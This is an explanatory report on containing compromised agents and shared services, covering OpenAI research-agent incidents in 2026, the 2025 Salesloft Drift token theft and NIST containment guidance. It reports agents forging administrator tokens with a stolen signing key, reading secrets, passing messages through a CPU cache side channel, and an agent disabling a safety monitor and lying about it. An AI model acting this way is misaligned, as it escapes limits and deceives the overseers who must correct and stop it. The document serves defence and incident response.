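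A compromised package service also endangers the workloads that download from it. On 9 July, a workload stored its own version of a container image (the files from which a container starts) in Artifactory under the name of a trusted image. Any workload that requested the trusted image could then have received and run the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Separate accounts would not have protected those workloads, because they would have been making ordinary requests under their own accounts.

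### Why deleting accounts did not end the access

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. They used it to sign a token that named an administrator. Artifactory accepts any such token signed with that key.

At that point, separate identities can mislead an investigator. Suppose each workload has its own account, and an agent with the signing key makes a token in the name of an unrelated training job. The log then attributes the agent's actions to the training job. If the operator blocks that job's account, the job stops, but the agent can make another token under a different name.

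Deleting an agent's account has the same weakness. It locks out an agent that logs in with a password, but an agent with the signing key can make a token for another administrator and create a new account for itself each time the operator deletes the old one.

On 19 July, agents running a different research model in a separate evaluation found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. They used it to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. Stopping every run that had taken part in the theft six days earlier would not have prevented this. OpenAI points out that agents that can make new administrator credentials don't need to keep a hidden program running on the server. A search only for such programs would have missed these agents.

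Responders have to replace the signing key and make sure the service rejects the old one. They also have to close the route by which the key leaked, or the agents can steal its replacement. Rejecting the old key also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it, so workloads that hold those tokens need new ones before they can continue. A signing key is therefore a shared dependency even when each workload has its own account.

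On the same day, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't say how it replaced them or whether doing so interrupted legitimate work.

### From the alert of 19 July to the last shutdown

The alert that finally led to a wide response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual calls by Artifactory's cloud roles. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read the secrets, took control of a machine running Artifactory, and created another administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after an agent created it.

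Individual Artifactory accounts might have shortened the search for the responsible runs, but perhaps not by much. The suspicious calls came from the service's own roles, so they would have identified the responsible agent only if the service had passed along the caller's identity. The same limit applies to AWS's agent gateway.

OpenAI then widened the containment in stages:

| Date in July | What OpenAI did | What this affected |
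|---|---|---|
| 19 | Stopped the active ExploitGym runs | One evaluation |
| 20, first hours | Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created, and ended six groups of containers that they had started | What the agents had built or used |
| 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from starting at all | One evaluation |
| 20 | Denied all outbound network access at first, and cut off access to Artifactory | All workloads in the research environment |
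| After the 20th (no exact date given) | Removed Artifactory from the research environment | All workloads that had used it |
| By 23 | Received reports that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and locked away the model files | One family of models |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | One model and its derivatives |
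| 29 | Shut down another saved version from the same family, which had little traffic | One overlooked version |

The first measures were narrow and depended on responders finding every run, repository and account involved. Cutting off the network and the package service didn't require them to know which agents were responsible. That mattered because the agents had gained administrator control of part of the infrastructure, and there might have been accounts or copied keys that nobody had found yet. But the cutoffs also applied to workloads whose agents had never used the message board.

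OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the disruption. After the incident, the company paused its frontier models in the research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Four weeks later, on 18 August, a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments. According to a later OpenAI post, the company did not restart a large training run until 28 August.

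Sharing Artifactory caused only part of this delay. OpenAI was also raising its security standards, partly because it had found that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Still, examining workloads one at a time takes longer when they have relied on the same service, because each one needs another way to get what the service provided.

To shut down the models, OpenAI needed a complete list of the models it was running and the workloads that used them, just as an operator tracing the users of a shared key needs to know about every shadow agent. Staff had reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, but six days later somebody found another version still in use. Better package credentials might not have revealed it, since a credential issued to a workload doesn't necessarily identify the model that the workload runs.

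OpenAI had already separated its research environment from the systems that serve customers, and this did limit the damage. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. The separation probably made it easier to remove the package service from research altogether, since nobody had to weigh the removal against an outage of ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Most of OpenAI's infrastructure changes limit what workloads and shared services can reach. Research clusters may connect only to a short list of approved outside destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another system, but they can use a service that provides cached web content when a task needs it. Firewalls outside the workload's own sandbox enforce these rules, and further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from rewriting them.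 OpenAI has removed some vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain.

If Artifactory has no route to the internet, an agent that takes it over can't use it to reach the internet, whichever account the agent started with. Separate identities alone wouldn't prevent this. But the cached web service is also a shared dependency, so a flaw in it could affect every workload that uses it, and shutting it down would interrupt them all. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk by giving access only to workflows that need it.

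OpenAI could also have given the cybersecurity evaluations their own package service, stocked in advance and with no outside connection. This would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise what users share. The software would have had the same flaws, but on 27 June responders could have shut down that copy without affecting anyone else's training or tests. Engineers would have had to run and patch another server, and the separate service wouldn't have stopped the first notes, which agents left during ordinary training runs. OpenAI's timeline includes a second Artifactory instance in June, but not how workloads were divided between the two.

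The published changes don't include a separate package credential for each workload. To stop agents, OpenAI is instead developing tools that halt evaluations by workload type, agent type or test. A responder could use them to stop every ExploitGym run at once without first finding out which credentials the agents hold, but the tools wouldn't cancel those credentials.

OpenAI has also expanded its automated monitoring of what agents do and of the reasoning they write out as they work. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. It bases this on tests it ran after the break-in, when it already knew what to look for. The page would also have helped only if staff had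 stopped the run, which the people who received the alert on 27 June did not do. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, but an automatic stop at the company failed in September.

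## An automatic stop that did not work: OpenAI, September 2026

On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. Its task was to find information, and it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert and a person acknowledged it within minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand.

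OpenAI published a report on the incident five days later. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the incident was the first unauthorised internet access the company had disclosed since August, when it announced tighter controls after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Which step failed

Before a run can be stopped, a person or a program has to detect the problem and decide to end the run. Then the decision has to be carried out.

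According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The monitoring may have missed other attempts by the model, though. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which appears to be machine-written, mentions a later review that found some that had raised no alert.

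The automatic shutdown should have ended the run and didn't, so execution clearly failed. The press accounts give no cause. The closest they come is a sentence Forkast quotes from OpenAI's report, which places the manual stop two and a half hours later, "when this was resolved". If "this" means the fault in the shutdown, staff may have been unable to stop the run until they repaired it, and the manual and automatic stops may have relied on the same broken part. If it means the alert, staff may have spent the time working out what the model had done.

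The decision is therefore hard to judge, because acknowledging an alert shows only that somebody has seen it. The responder may have decided at once to stop the run but struggled to do it, or may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had already worked.

The run continued for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after the behaviour that set off the alert. Instant detection would have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes, while a working shutdown could have shortened it by about two and a half hours.

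### The stopping tools announced in August

OpenAI had described several ways of stopping runs in August, some of them unfinished:

| Measure | Status in August |
|---|---|
| Monitoring all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Paging staff about the most serious alerts | In use |
| Expecting staff to pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes | In use |
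| Halting evaluations by workload type, agent type or evaluation task | In development |
| Ending an evaluation when nobody answers a page | In development |
| Shutting down automatically whenever a problem is severe | Eventual goal |

The 30-minute rule favours stopping, but a run could still continue for an hour after OpenAI's monitoring detects a concern, even if the monitoring and the staff both meet their targets. This is because OpenAI, in its post of 18 August, also aimed to issue each alert within 30 minutes of detection.

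In the September incident, the alert came early enough that the rule would have required a pause about 45 minutes after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the run roughly two hours after that point. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and the press accounts don't say how severe this one was. But OpenAI's technical report gives the violation of a critical security boundary as an example of a most severe alert, and unauthorised internet access would probably qualify.

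Some form of automatic shutdown evidently existed by 20 September, at least for this training run. It was probably not the mechanism planned for unanswered pages, because OpenAI had described that as a tool for evaluations, and somebody answered this page within three minutes. The accounts don't show whether the tools for halting a whole type of workload were ready. OpenAI had also promised in August to clarify who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which matters when an automatic stop fails and someone has to act quickly.

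OpenAI's products for outside developers also show that an alert and a stop are separate functions. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, explains that the company can block some conversations because it can recognise a new request as a continuation of an earlier one. For other requests, it can alert the developer, but the conversation carries on. This is probably because nothing in those requests links one to the next. As with a shared key, OpenAI can't cut off one conversation if it can't tell which requests belong to it.

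### The pause and the return without live internet

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the report quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a trained model. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, described the pause more broadly, writing on X that "all inference" for these models had stopped. He probably meant use inside the company. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays a report by The Verge, describes the inference that later resumed as internal.

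Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and do more red-teaming, which means having people or agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither condition mentions the failed shutdown, although the red-teaming may have covered it. NDTV Profit quotes a passage from the safety case, OpenAI's argument for why the run was safe enough to start. In it, the company had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The passage doesn't cover what would happen after detection.

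OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but did not bring back the model involved. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a new run with additional work on the model's behaviour.

The other models came back without live internet access. Their agents can still use browsers and run code, but they browse an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI plans to keep this arrangement until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

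An agent that misbehaves offline can do less damage before somebody stops it, so this change makes the automatic stop less critical, though still necessary. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Some of these let agents escape from virtual machines, the software computers that keep each agent apart from the machine it runs on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

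### What a broad pause costs, and why a narrow one may not have been enough

OpenAI wrote that its pause after the July incident came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million, not counting the delayed research or the engineers' time.

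A broad pause also interrupts safety work, much of which involves running the most capable models with tools. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments before other research. In September, the red-teaming that would end the pause needed agents with tools, so OpenAI must have used less capable models for it or made an exception.

People may also hesitate to raise the alarm. A responder who expects one confirmed alert to halt research across the company has a strong reason to look for an innocent explanation first. Acting early is less risky if the responder can stop a single run and restart it an hour later.

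OpenAI could have paused only the runs with the same faulty configuration. It hasn't explained in detail why it went further, so what follows is interpretation. As in July, a narrower pause would have depended on finding every run and agent involved. If the monitoring had missed attempts even in the run where it raised an alert, a lack of alerts in other runs would have been weak evidence that they had none. Transluce, an independent research firm, also reported that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend, and OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about it. Any run that continued would also have relied on an automatic shutdown that had just failed in another run.

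The later tests give some support to this caution, although they can't have prompted it. In one of them, agents on separate virtual machines exchanged secrets without a network connection. One agent pushed chosen data out of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and the other timed how long the data took to reload. The Vanguard USA describes how the agents read the fast and slow reloads as a message. A diagram of accounts and network connections would probably have left out the processor they shared. Stopping one agent would not have removed what it had already passed to the other.

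The pause was still narrower than it could have been. Going by the wording of OpenAI's report, less capable models could keep running, and so could inference without tools. Exempting inference without tools is sensible because a model that can only return text cannot send a network request, even if the network is badly configured.

### Testing the whole stop

OpenAI could have found the fault only by letting an alert trigger a real shutdown and then checking that the run had ended. Tests of whether the monitoring raises an alert and whether staff answer their pages would both have passed on 20 September.

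An operator can test the automatic stop with a harmless run that deliberately breaks a rule. The alert should take its normal route without anyone intervening. Someone then checks from outside the run that the process has ended, that no network traffic is coming from it, that services reject its credentials, and that the scheduler hasn't restarted it. The operator should also time each step, and repeat the test after any change to the monitoring or the infrastructure.

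Such tests disrupt training fairly little, because a training run saves its progress at intervals and can restart from the last save. If it saves every 30 minutes, an unexpected stop loses 15 minutes of work on average. False alarms are tolerable for the same reason, so automatic stops are easier to justify in training than in a service that customers are using.

The stop also has to work without relying on whatever it is stopping. Suppose a training program checks for a stop message after each batch. If the program hangs, it never reads the message, and an agent that has taken control of the machine could delete the message. A command from outside, such as one that makes the cluster's management software remove the container, avoids both problems. If the stop command travels over the network and responders cut off the network before sending it, the run will continue offline.

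It isn't known whether a dependency of this kind caused OpenAI's failure, but other findings show that the risk is real. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The Vanguard USA also mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it. A shutdown that waits for an alert won't start if the agent has switched off the monitor, so the agent must not have permissions over the monitor or the stop.

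*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) discusses the delay alongside a push by American lawmakers for AI kill switches. A law that only required companies to have such a switch would have changed little here, because OpenAI already had one. A requirement to test the switch and report the results would be more useful.

A second stop helps if it is independent of the first. Two stops that each fail one time in 20, for unrelated reasons, will both fail about once in 400 attempts. But if both send their commands through the same scheduler, one fault there can disable both. The second stop could be a short-lived credential that something outside the run has to keep renewing, so the operator doesn't have to get a command through to the run. However, a failure in the renewal system would cut off every run that depends on it.

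## Withdrawing an integration used by hundreds of companies: Salesloft Drift, August 2025

In August 2025, intruders used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites, to copy customer records from hundreds of those companies. A connection between different companies' systems has several owners, so ending that access took decisions by Salesloft, which owns Drift; by Salesforce and Google, whose services held the data; and by Drift's customers. OpenAI, by contrast, could shut down its package service without asking anyone because it owned both the service and the work that depended on it.

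Human intruders, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, carried out the thefts. They used the chat agent's tokens from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The agent did not act on its own, though the headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent".

### Why one supplier held everyone's tokens

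Companies use Salesforce's online system to keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. An administrator connected Drift to it by logging in to Salesforce from Drift's settings and approving the connection. This is an OAuth integration, in which a customer allows one company's software to use the customer's data at another company. The software receives tokens instead of the customer's password.

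Drift held refresh tokens as well as access tokens, which gave it standing access. Refresh tokens save the user from signing in again, according to Workato's *Salesforce*, a guide to connecting a different product. A website chat has some need for them, because visitors write at all hours and no administrator is there to approve each lookup.

What such a connection can access depends largely on who approved it. CrankWheel's *Salesforce Integration*, a guide for another product, explains that the software can see and do whatever the approving user can, and that its OAuth scopes don't limit which records it can reach. If Drift worked the same way, an administrator who connected it from an account with broad permissions gave it access to nearly everything in the company's Salesforce system.

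Each customer approved its own connection, so any one of them could cut Drift off without affecting the others, unlike the workloads at OpenAI, which had no such separation. But the intruders collected many customers' tokens from Drift's AWS environment. Companies that had never dealt with one another therefore shared a dependency on that environment, and a customer reviewing its Salesforce account would have seen only its own connection.

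Salesloft published its notices, including findings by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, on what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant found that the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and that they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. They later got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Mandiant's final summary adds that they copied secrets from environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start, which may be how they moved between systems. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody yet knew how the intruders had got into the GitHub account.

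### What the intruders took

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the thefts. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruders exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google thinks these credentials were the main aim. Customers often paste such secrets into support requests, so the access given to a chat window on one company's website could lead intruders to the cloud accounts of that company's customers.

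The number of victims depends on what one counts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially impacted organisations. The first notice in Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), from 26 August, reported possible access to the data of a "small number" of customers. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, because the stolen tokens didn't always work.

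### Who could cut what

A customer could disconnect its own Drift. Salesloft could cancel Drift's tokens for everyone, and Salesforce could refuse Drift, or every Salesloft product, for all customers at once. Over four weeks, the companies used all of these powers:

| Date in 2025 | Step | Who decided | Who lost service | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Drift customers that used Salesforce | Log in again to reconnect |
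| About 27 August | Asked customers to replace API keys | Each customer | That customer's Drift links, until it entered a new key | Revoke the old key at each service |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce | Salesforce | All Drift customers that used Salesforce | Work without the link |
| 28 August | Revoked Drift Email tokens and disabled the link to Google Workspace | Google | Workspace customers that used Drift | Check the mailboxes they had connected |
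| 28 August, announced 19:16 UTC | Disabled all Salesloft connections | Salesforce | All Salesloft customers that used Salesforce | Import records by file |
| 5 September | Took Drift offline | Salesloft | All Drift customers | Find another way to talk to website visitors |
| 7 September | Reconnected Salesloft products other than Drift | Salesforce | Drift stayed disconnected | Reconcile records with Salesloft's staff |
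| 16 September | Brought Drift back online | Salesloft | Some integrations were still off | Set up the chat again |

The revocation of 20 August came two days after the last theft that Google has dated. Salesloft asked administrators to approve the connection again, and any customer that quickly did so gave Drift a new token before anyone knew how the intruders had obtained the old one. This may have done no harm, since Google reports no later thefts. But as with OpenAI's quick rebuild, service resumed before anyone had found all the ways an intruder could get in.

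Salesloft also said at first, wrongly, that the problem didn't affect customers that had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, and that someone had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for about a week after Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce ones.

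Salesloft could end the OAuth connections itself by changing the keys Drift used to identify itself. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, fixed credentials they had created at those services and entered into Drift. Those customers had to revoke the API keys themselves at the services that had issued them. Salesloft asked them to do so in late August and was still asking on 5 September.

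Salesforce's second step on 28 August affected companies that had never used Drift, because it cut off Salesloft's main product, which sales staff use to plan and send emails and make calls. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a log of the disruption, suggests that the company had little warning. Forty-three minutes after Salesforce announced the step, Salesloft posted that it was investigating reports of disconnects and sync errors. It did not name Salesforce's decision as the cause until almost three hours later.

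The product kept running. Staff could still make calls, book meetings and work through planned emails, and Salesloft's AI agents continued with the data from the last synchronisation. But new activity no longer reached Salesforce, changes to customer records stopped passing between the two systems, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. The effects also reached a third supplier, Orum, which warned its users that they might see errors and offered to help them set up a different integration (*Salesforce and Salesloft*, 2025).

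On 5 September, Salesloft took all of Drift offline. The chat stopped loading on customers' websites, even at companies that had never connected Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to the same day, either because suspicious activity had continued until then or because Mandiant counted the shutdown as the end.

Salesforce restored the other Salesloft connections on 7 September, after Mandiant checked Salesloft's repairs. The two systems had been changing separately for ten days, so Salesloft's staff had to reconcile each customer's records before switching synchronisation back on. Salesloft closed its log of the disruption on 29 October. Drift's chat and reporting returned on 16 September, and its integrations came back gradually. Salesforce marked its advisory as resolved in June 2026 but had not announced in it any reconnection of Drift.

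### What Cloudflare found and replaced

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, kept its support cases in Salesforce and used Drift to let website visitors contact it. According to Cloudflare (2025), the intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. They spent several days learning how the data was organised and how many requests they could make without attracting attention. On 17 August, they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct what had happened from the remaining logs.

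When Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, Cloudflare did not know that intruders had used its connection and had no reason to link the revocation to its own systems. Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, six days after the bulk theft.

Cloudflare's staff then had to find all of the company's connections to Salesloft. They disabled the Drift user account in Salesforce, revoked the connection's client ID and secrets, and removed Salesloft's software and browser extensions from the company's systems. They also disconnected every other outside product from Salesforce. Between 26 and 29 August, they began reconnecting these products one at a time, each with new secrets and stricter controls. Cloudflare decided to replace those secrets weekly from then on. It also replaced credentials for its other outside internet services, in case the stolen text contained something that gave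 access to them.

Cloudflare's staff then searched the stolen text for secrets, using tools they wrote to find known patterns and strings random enough to be keys. They found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. The company had issued the tokens itself, so it could replace them, and it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Cloudflare could not revoke secrets that belonged to other companies, such as an AWS key that a customer might have pasted into a support request. It could only warn them. It formally notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the bulk theft, and told them to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised. A customer that didn't read the warning may have left an exposed key in use.

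Google gave all affected companies similar instructions, telling them to search their Salesforce records for words such as "password" and for "AKIA", which marks a long-term AWS key, and to run TruffleHog, a program that finds secrets in text. The intruders seem to have had the same tool. On 9 August, before the intruders entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone used TruffleHog to test a customer's Cloudflare token, which was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the intruders may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

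Other companies had to look for less direct connections to Drift. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift when it learned of the problem on 23 August and began checking which of its suppliers used Drift. Elastic, a search software company, investigated without having been notified. Its Salesforce data was unaffected, but it found that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. It might have missed this if it had waited for a notice about Salesforce.

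### Would narrower grants have helped?

At Cloudflare, all the stolen data came from support cases. A website chat tool may need to create a case, but it's hard to see why it would need to read every old one. Cloudflare doesn't describe the exact permissions it gave Drift, but it now advises companies to give each outside product only the access it needs and never to connect one through an administrator's account.

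Such limits are possible in Salesforce. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* describes a different product, whose core integration uses a dedicated Salesforce user. That user needs access to only four kinds of record, none of them support cases. If Drift had used a similar user, the intruders would probably have taken names and contact details from Cloudflare but not the 104 tokens. The companies would still have lost personal data, and those whose chat needed to read support cases would have lost the cases too.

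The best evidence concerns limiting where a token works. Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and intruders tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that Salesforce refused the attempts because they came from an address Okta had not approved. This is Okta's account of its own defences, and it sells related products, but it shows a single setting stopping the same kind of stolen token.

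Other customers could also have used the setting. Okta's follow-up, *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), notes that Drift had published the IP addresses it used before the attack took place, and that Salesforce lets customers restrict a connected app to certain addresses. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, calls the setting "Enforce IP restrictions". Okta says restricting both software and staff took significant effort, because all its employees had to connect through a company network. Restricting Drift alone should have been easier, since its addresses were already known.

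An address limit doesn't stop requests sent from the supplier's own servers. The intruders had been inside Drift's AWS environment, so they might have been able to send requests from there if requests from their own machines had been blocked. Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that received it, so that the token is useless without that program's private key. This protection also fails if the intruders can copy the key along with the token.

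Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped little, because Drift also held refresh tokens. Even if an administrator had to approve access every hour, which would be impractical for a website chat, the intruders would have had enough time for a three-minute export. But the bulk theft from Cloudflare came four and a half days after the intruders first logged in, so an alert on a login from an unfamiliar address would have given the company time to disconnect Drift.

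Narrower grants would therefore have reduced the loss at each customer, in some cases to nothing. They would not have prevented the theft of the tokens from Drift. Salesloft would still have had to cancel all the tokens, because it could not assume that every customer had limited Drift's access correctly.

### Was the broad disconnection proportionate?

Disconnecting Drift again on 28 August is easy to defend. The intruders had already stolen its tokens once, and Google was by then advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers that had already reconnected lost the link a second time, but the alternative was to trust a supplier that didn't yet know how the intruders had got in. If anything, the step came late. Salesforce could have kept Drift disconnected after 20 August, although the companies then believed the damage was limited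 to one integration.

Salesforce's decision to disconnect Salesloft's other products is harder to judge. Salesforce called it "a precautionary measure", and Salesloft said there was no sign of malicious activity in those connections. Because of a fault in Drift, Salesloft customers that had never used it lost part of a working service for ten days.

But a lack of evidence was a weak sign of safety on 28 August. Salesloft's reassurance about Drift's other integrations had just proved wrong, and Mandiant had only recently begun its work. Salesloft ran both Drift and its main product, and the intruders might have moved from one to the other. If they had also taken the main product's tokens, they could have copied more data from many more companies in minutes. The disconnection led to delayed updates, manual imports and out-of-date forecasts, which customers could correct later, but they could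 not recover stolen data. Given what Salesforce knew at the time, the disconnection seems proportionate.

Mandiant's later findings partly support the suspicion. The intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account for months and had looked around the environments of both products. But Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main product's environment and confirmed that the two were technically separate, so the wider disconnection probably did not prevent any theft. Salesforce had no independent confirmation of this separation on 28 August, and it restored the connections almost immediately after getting one in early September. If Salesloft could have shown in August, with an outside test, that an intruder in Drift could not reach the main product's tokens, Salesforce would have had a good reason to disconnect only Drift.

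Salesforce used the same power again in June 2026, when it disabled another supplier's app, Klue Battlecards, after a security incident. The notice in Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) covers only that app, but the decision disconnected every company that used it, including any whose data the intruders had not accessed.

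## Agreeing containment with the owners of shared services

When Salesforce cut off Salesloft's products in August 2025, it had to quickly weigh the disruption against the risk. A company that owns both its agents and its shared services can weigh much of this beforehand. The service owners can agree which shutdowns responders may carry out on their own, which need a phone call first, and how dependants will keep working in the meantime.

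### NIST's six criteria

In 2012, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Revision 2 of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Special Publication 800-61). The guide lists six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. The right-hand column applies them to an agent that is misusing a package service.

| Criterion | What responders would ask |
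|---|---|
| Potential damage and theft | What could the agent alter or copy if it keeps its access? |
| Evidence preservation | Would the measure erase the agent's memory, files or logs? |
| Service availability | Which other workloads would lose their packages? |
| Time and resources | Can one person do it in minutes, or does it need a team? |
| Effectiveness | Does it end all of the agent's access or only some? |
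| Duration | Will it last for hours, for weeks or permanently? |

The criteria often conflict, and NIST doesn't rank them. Shutting down the package service, for example, limits damage but reduces availability. The length of the shutdown also matters, because a company might manage without the service for four hours but not for two weeks. Whether the shutdown is acceptable could therefore depend on whether a replacement is ready.

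NIST warns against delaying containment, since an attacker may use the time to gain more access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets a break-in continue may also be liable if the attacker then harms someone else. But containment can do damage too. In NIST's example, a malicious program regularly contacts another machine. When a responder unplugs the infected computer, the contact fails and the program overwrites the hard drive.

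NIST therefore recommends taking a snapshot of the system's current state before anyone changes the system. It also says these decisions are much easier when an organisation has already chosen a separate strategy for each major type of incident.

### What Revision 3 changed

In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which explains that technical details now change too often for one fixed document to cover them. The new version, Revision 3, is mostly a long table of recommendations, arranged to match NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. According to Revision 3, organisations in 2012 usually recovered from an incident within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

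Nelson and colleagues omit the older list of six criteria and suggest choosing a measure by the type of incident, how long the measure will last, and factors such as how critical the affected system is and how hard recovery would be. Preserving evidence now has its own entry elsewhere in the table. AWS's *Containment*, part of its guide for customers, still refers readers to the older list.

Revision 3 gives more guidance on who may act. It recommends that an organisation's policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems, and notes that senior leaders may keep the decision to shut down a critical service. It suggests letting security tools take some containment steps automatically, such as halting an infected container, while still allowing responders to choose others manually. An organisation can also authorise a supplier to act on its behalf, in which case the contract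 should state what the supplier may do on its own, such as whether it may deactivate a service immediately.

None of this guidance was written with AI responders in mind. Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that Revision 3 doesn't assume defenders use AI. He leaves open which incidents would justify new guidance.

### An inventory that works in both directions

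Robert Saul runs the AWS team that helps customers during security incidents. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, his slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, he reports that the service accounts, keys and tokens created for AI systems never appear in the inventories responders use. When an attacker takes over one of these identities, responders can't tell what it can access, how to revoke it, or which part of the business will stop working if they do. The slides give one experienced team's observations without figures, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

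Saul recommends an inventory that links each identity to the business function it supports. Each entry also lists the identity's permissions, normal behaviour and human owner, along with a tested revocation procedure.

That covers what an agent can reach. A shared service needs its own entry, which should record:

- its owner and a deputy, with phone numbers that work at night
- the credentials it accepts, and which workloads hold each one
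- the workloads that call it, and how soon each would fail without it
- whatever the service itself depends on, such as a database or a signing key

The time to failure helps responders decide whom to call. A running training job can usually wait, while a system that releases urgent fixes to a website may need the service within minutes.

The agent and the service need separate owners, or at least separate decisions about containment. Microsoft wants each agent's named owner to handle approvals and incident response. That owner can accept the loss of the agent's work but can't accept an outage on behalf of every other team that uses the service.

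### Finding the dependants

The easiest place to start is the service's access log. Sorting a few months of requests by credential and network address lists each caller and how often it calls. Nelson and colleagues suggest keeping an automatically updated map of network traffic, which would show many of the same connections.

Like the logs used to trim a role, an access log misses rare callers and merges those that share a credential or gateway. It also omits indirect dependants. If a build job downloads packages and the online shop runs whatever the job builds, the log contains only the build job. The log also doesn't show whether a caller could manage without the service. For example, a program may request a package every time it starts but use a stored copy if the request fails.

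The owner of a shared service can use a short planned interruption to find out what depends on it. The owner announces a time, makes the service refuse requests for ten minutes, and asks other teams to report what breaks. This can reveal indirect dependants and programs that nobody had registered.

But a ten-minute test can miss programs that depend on the service. A program that calls briefly once an hour, at a random minute, has a one-in-six chance of calling during the test. Four tests at unrelated times would catch it about 52% of the time (1 − (5/6)⁴). A test at noon would never catch a job that runs only at midnight. Some programs keep retrying for a quarter of an hour, so they would get through the test but fail in a longer outage.

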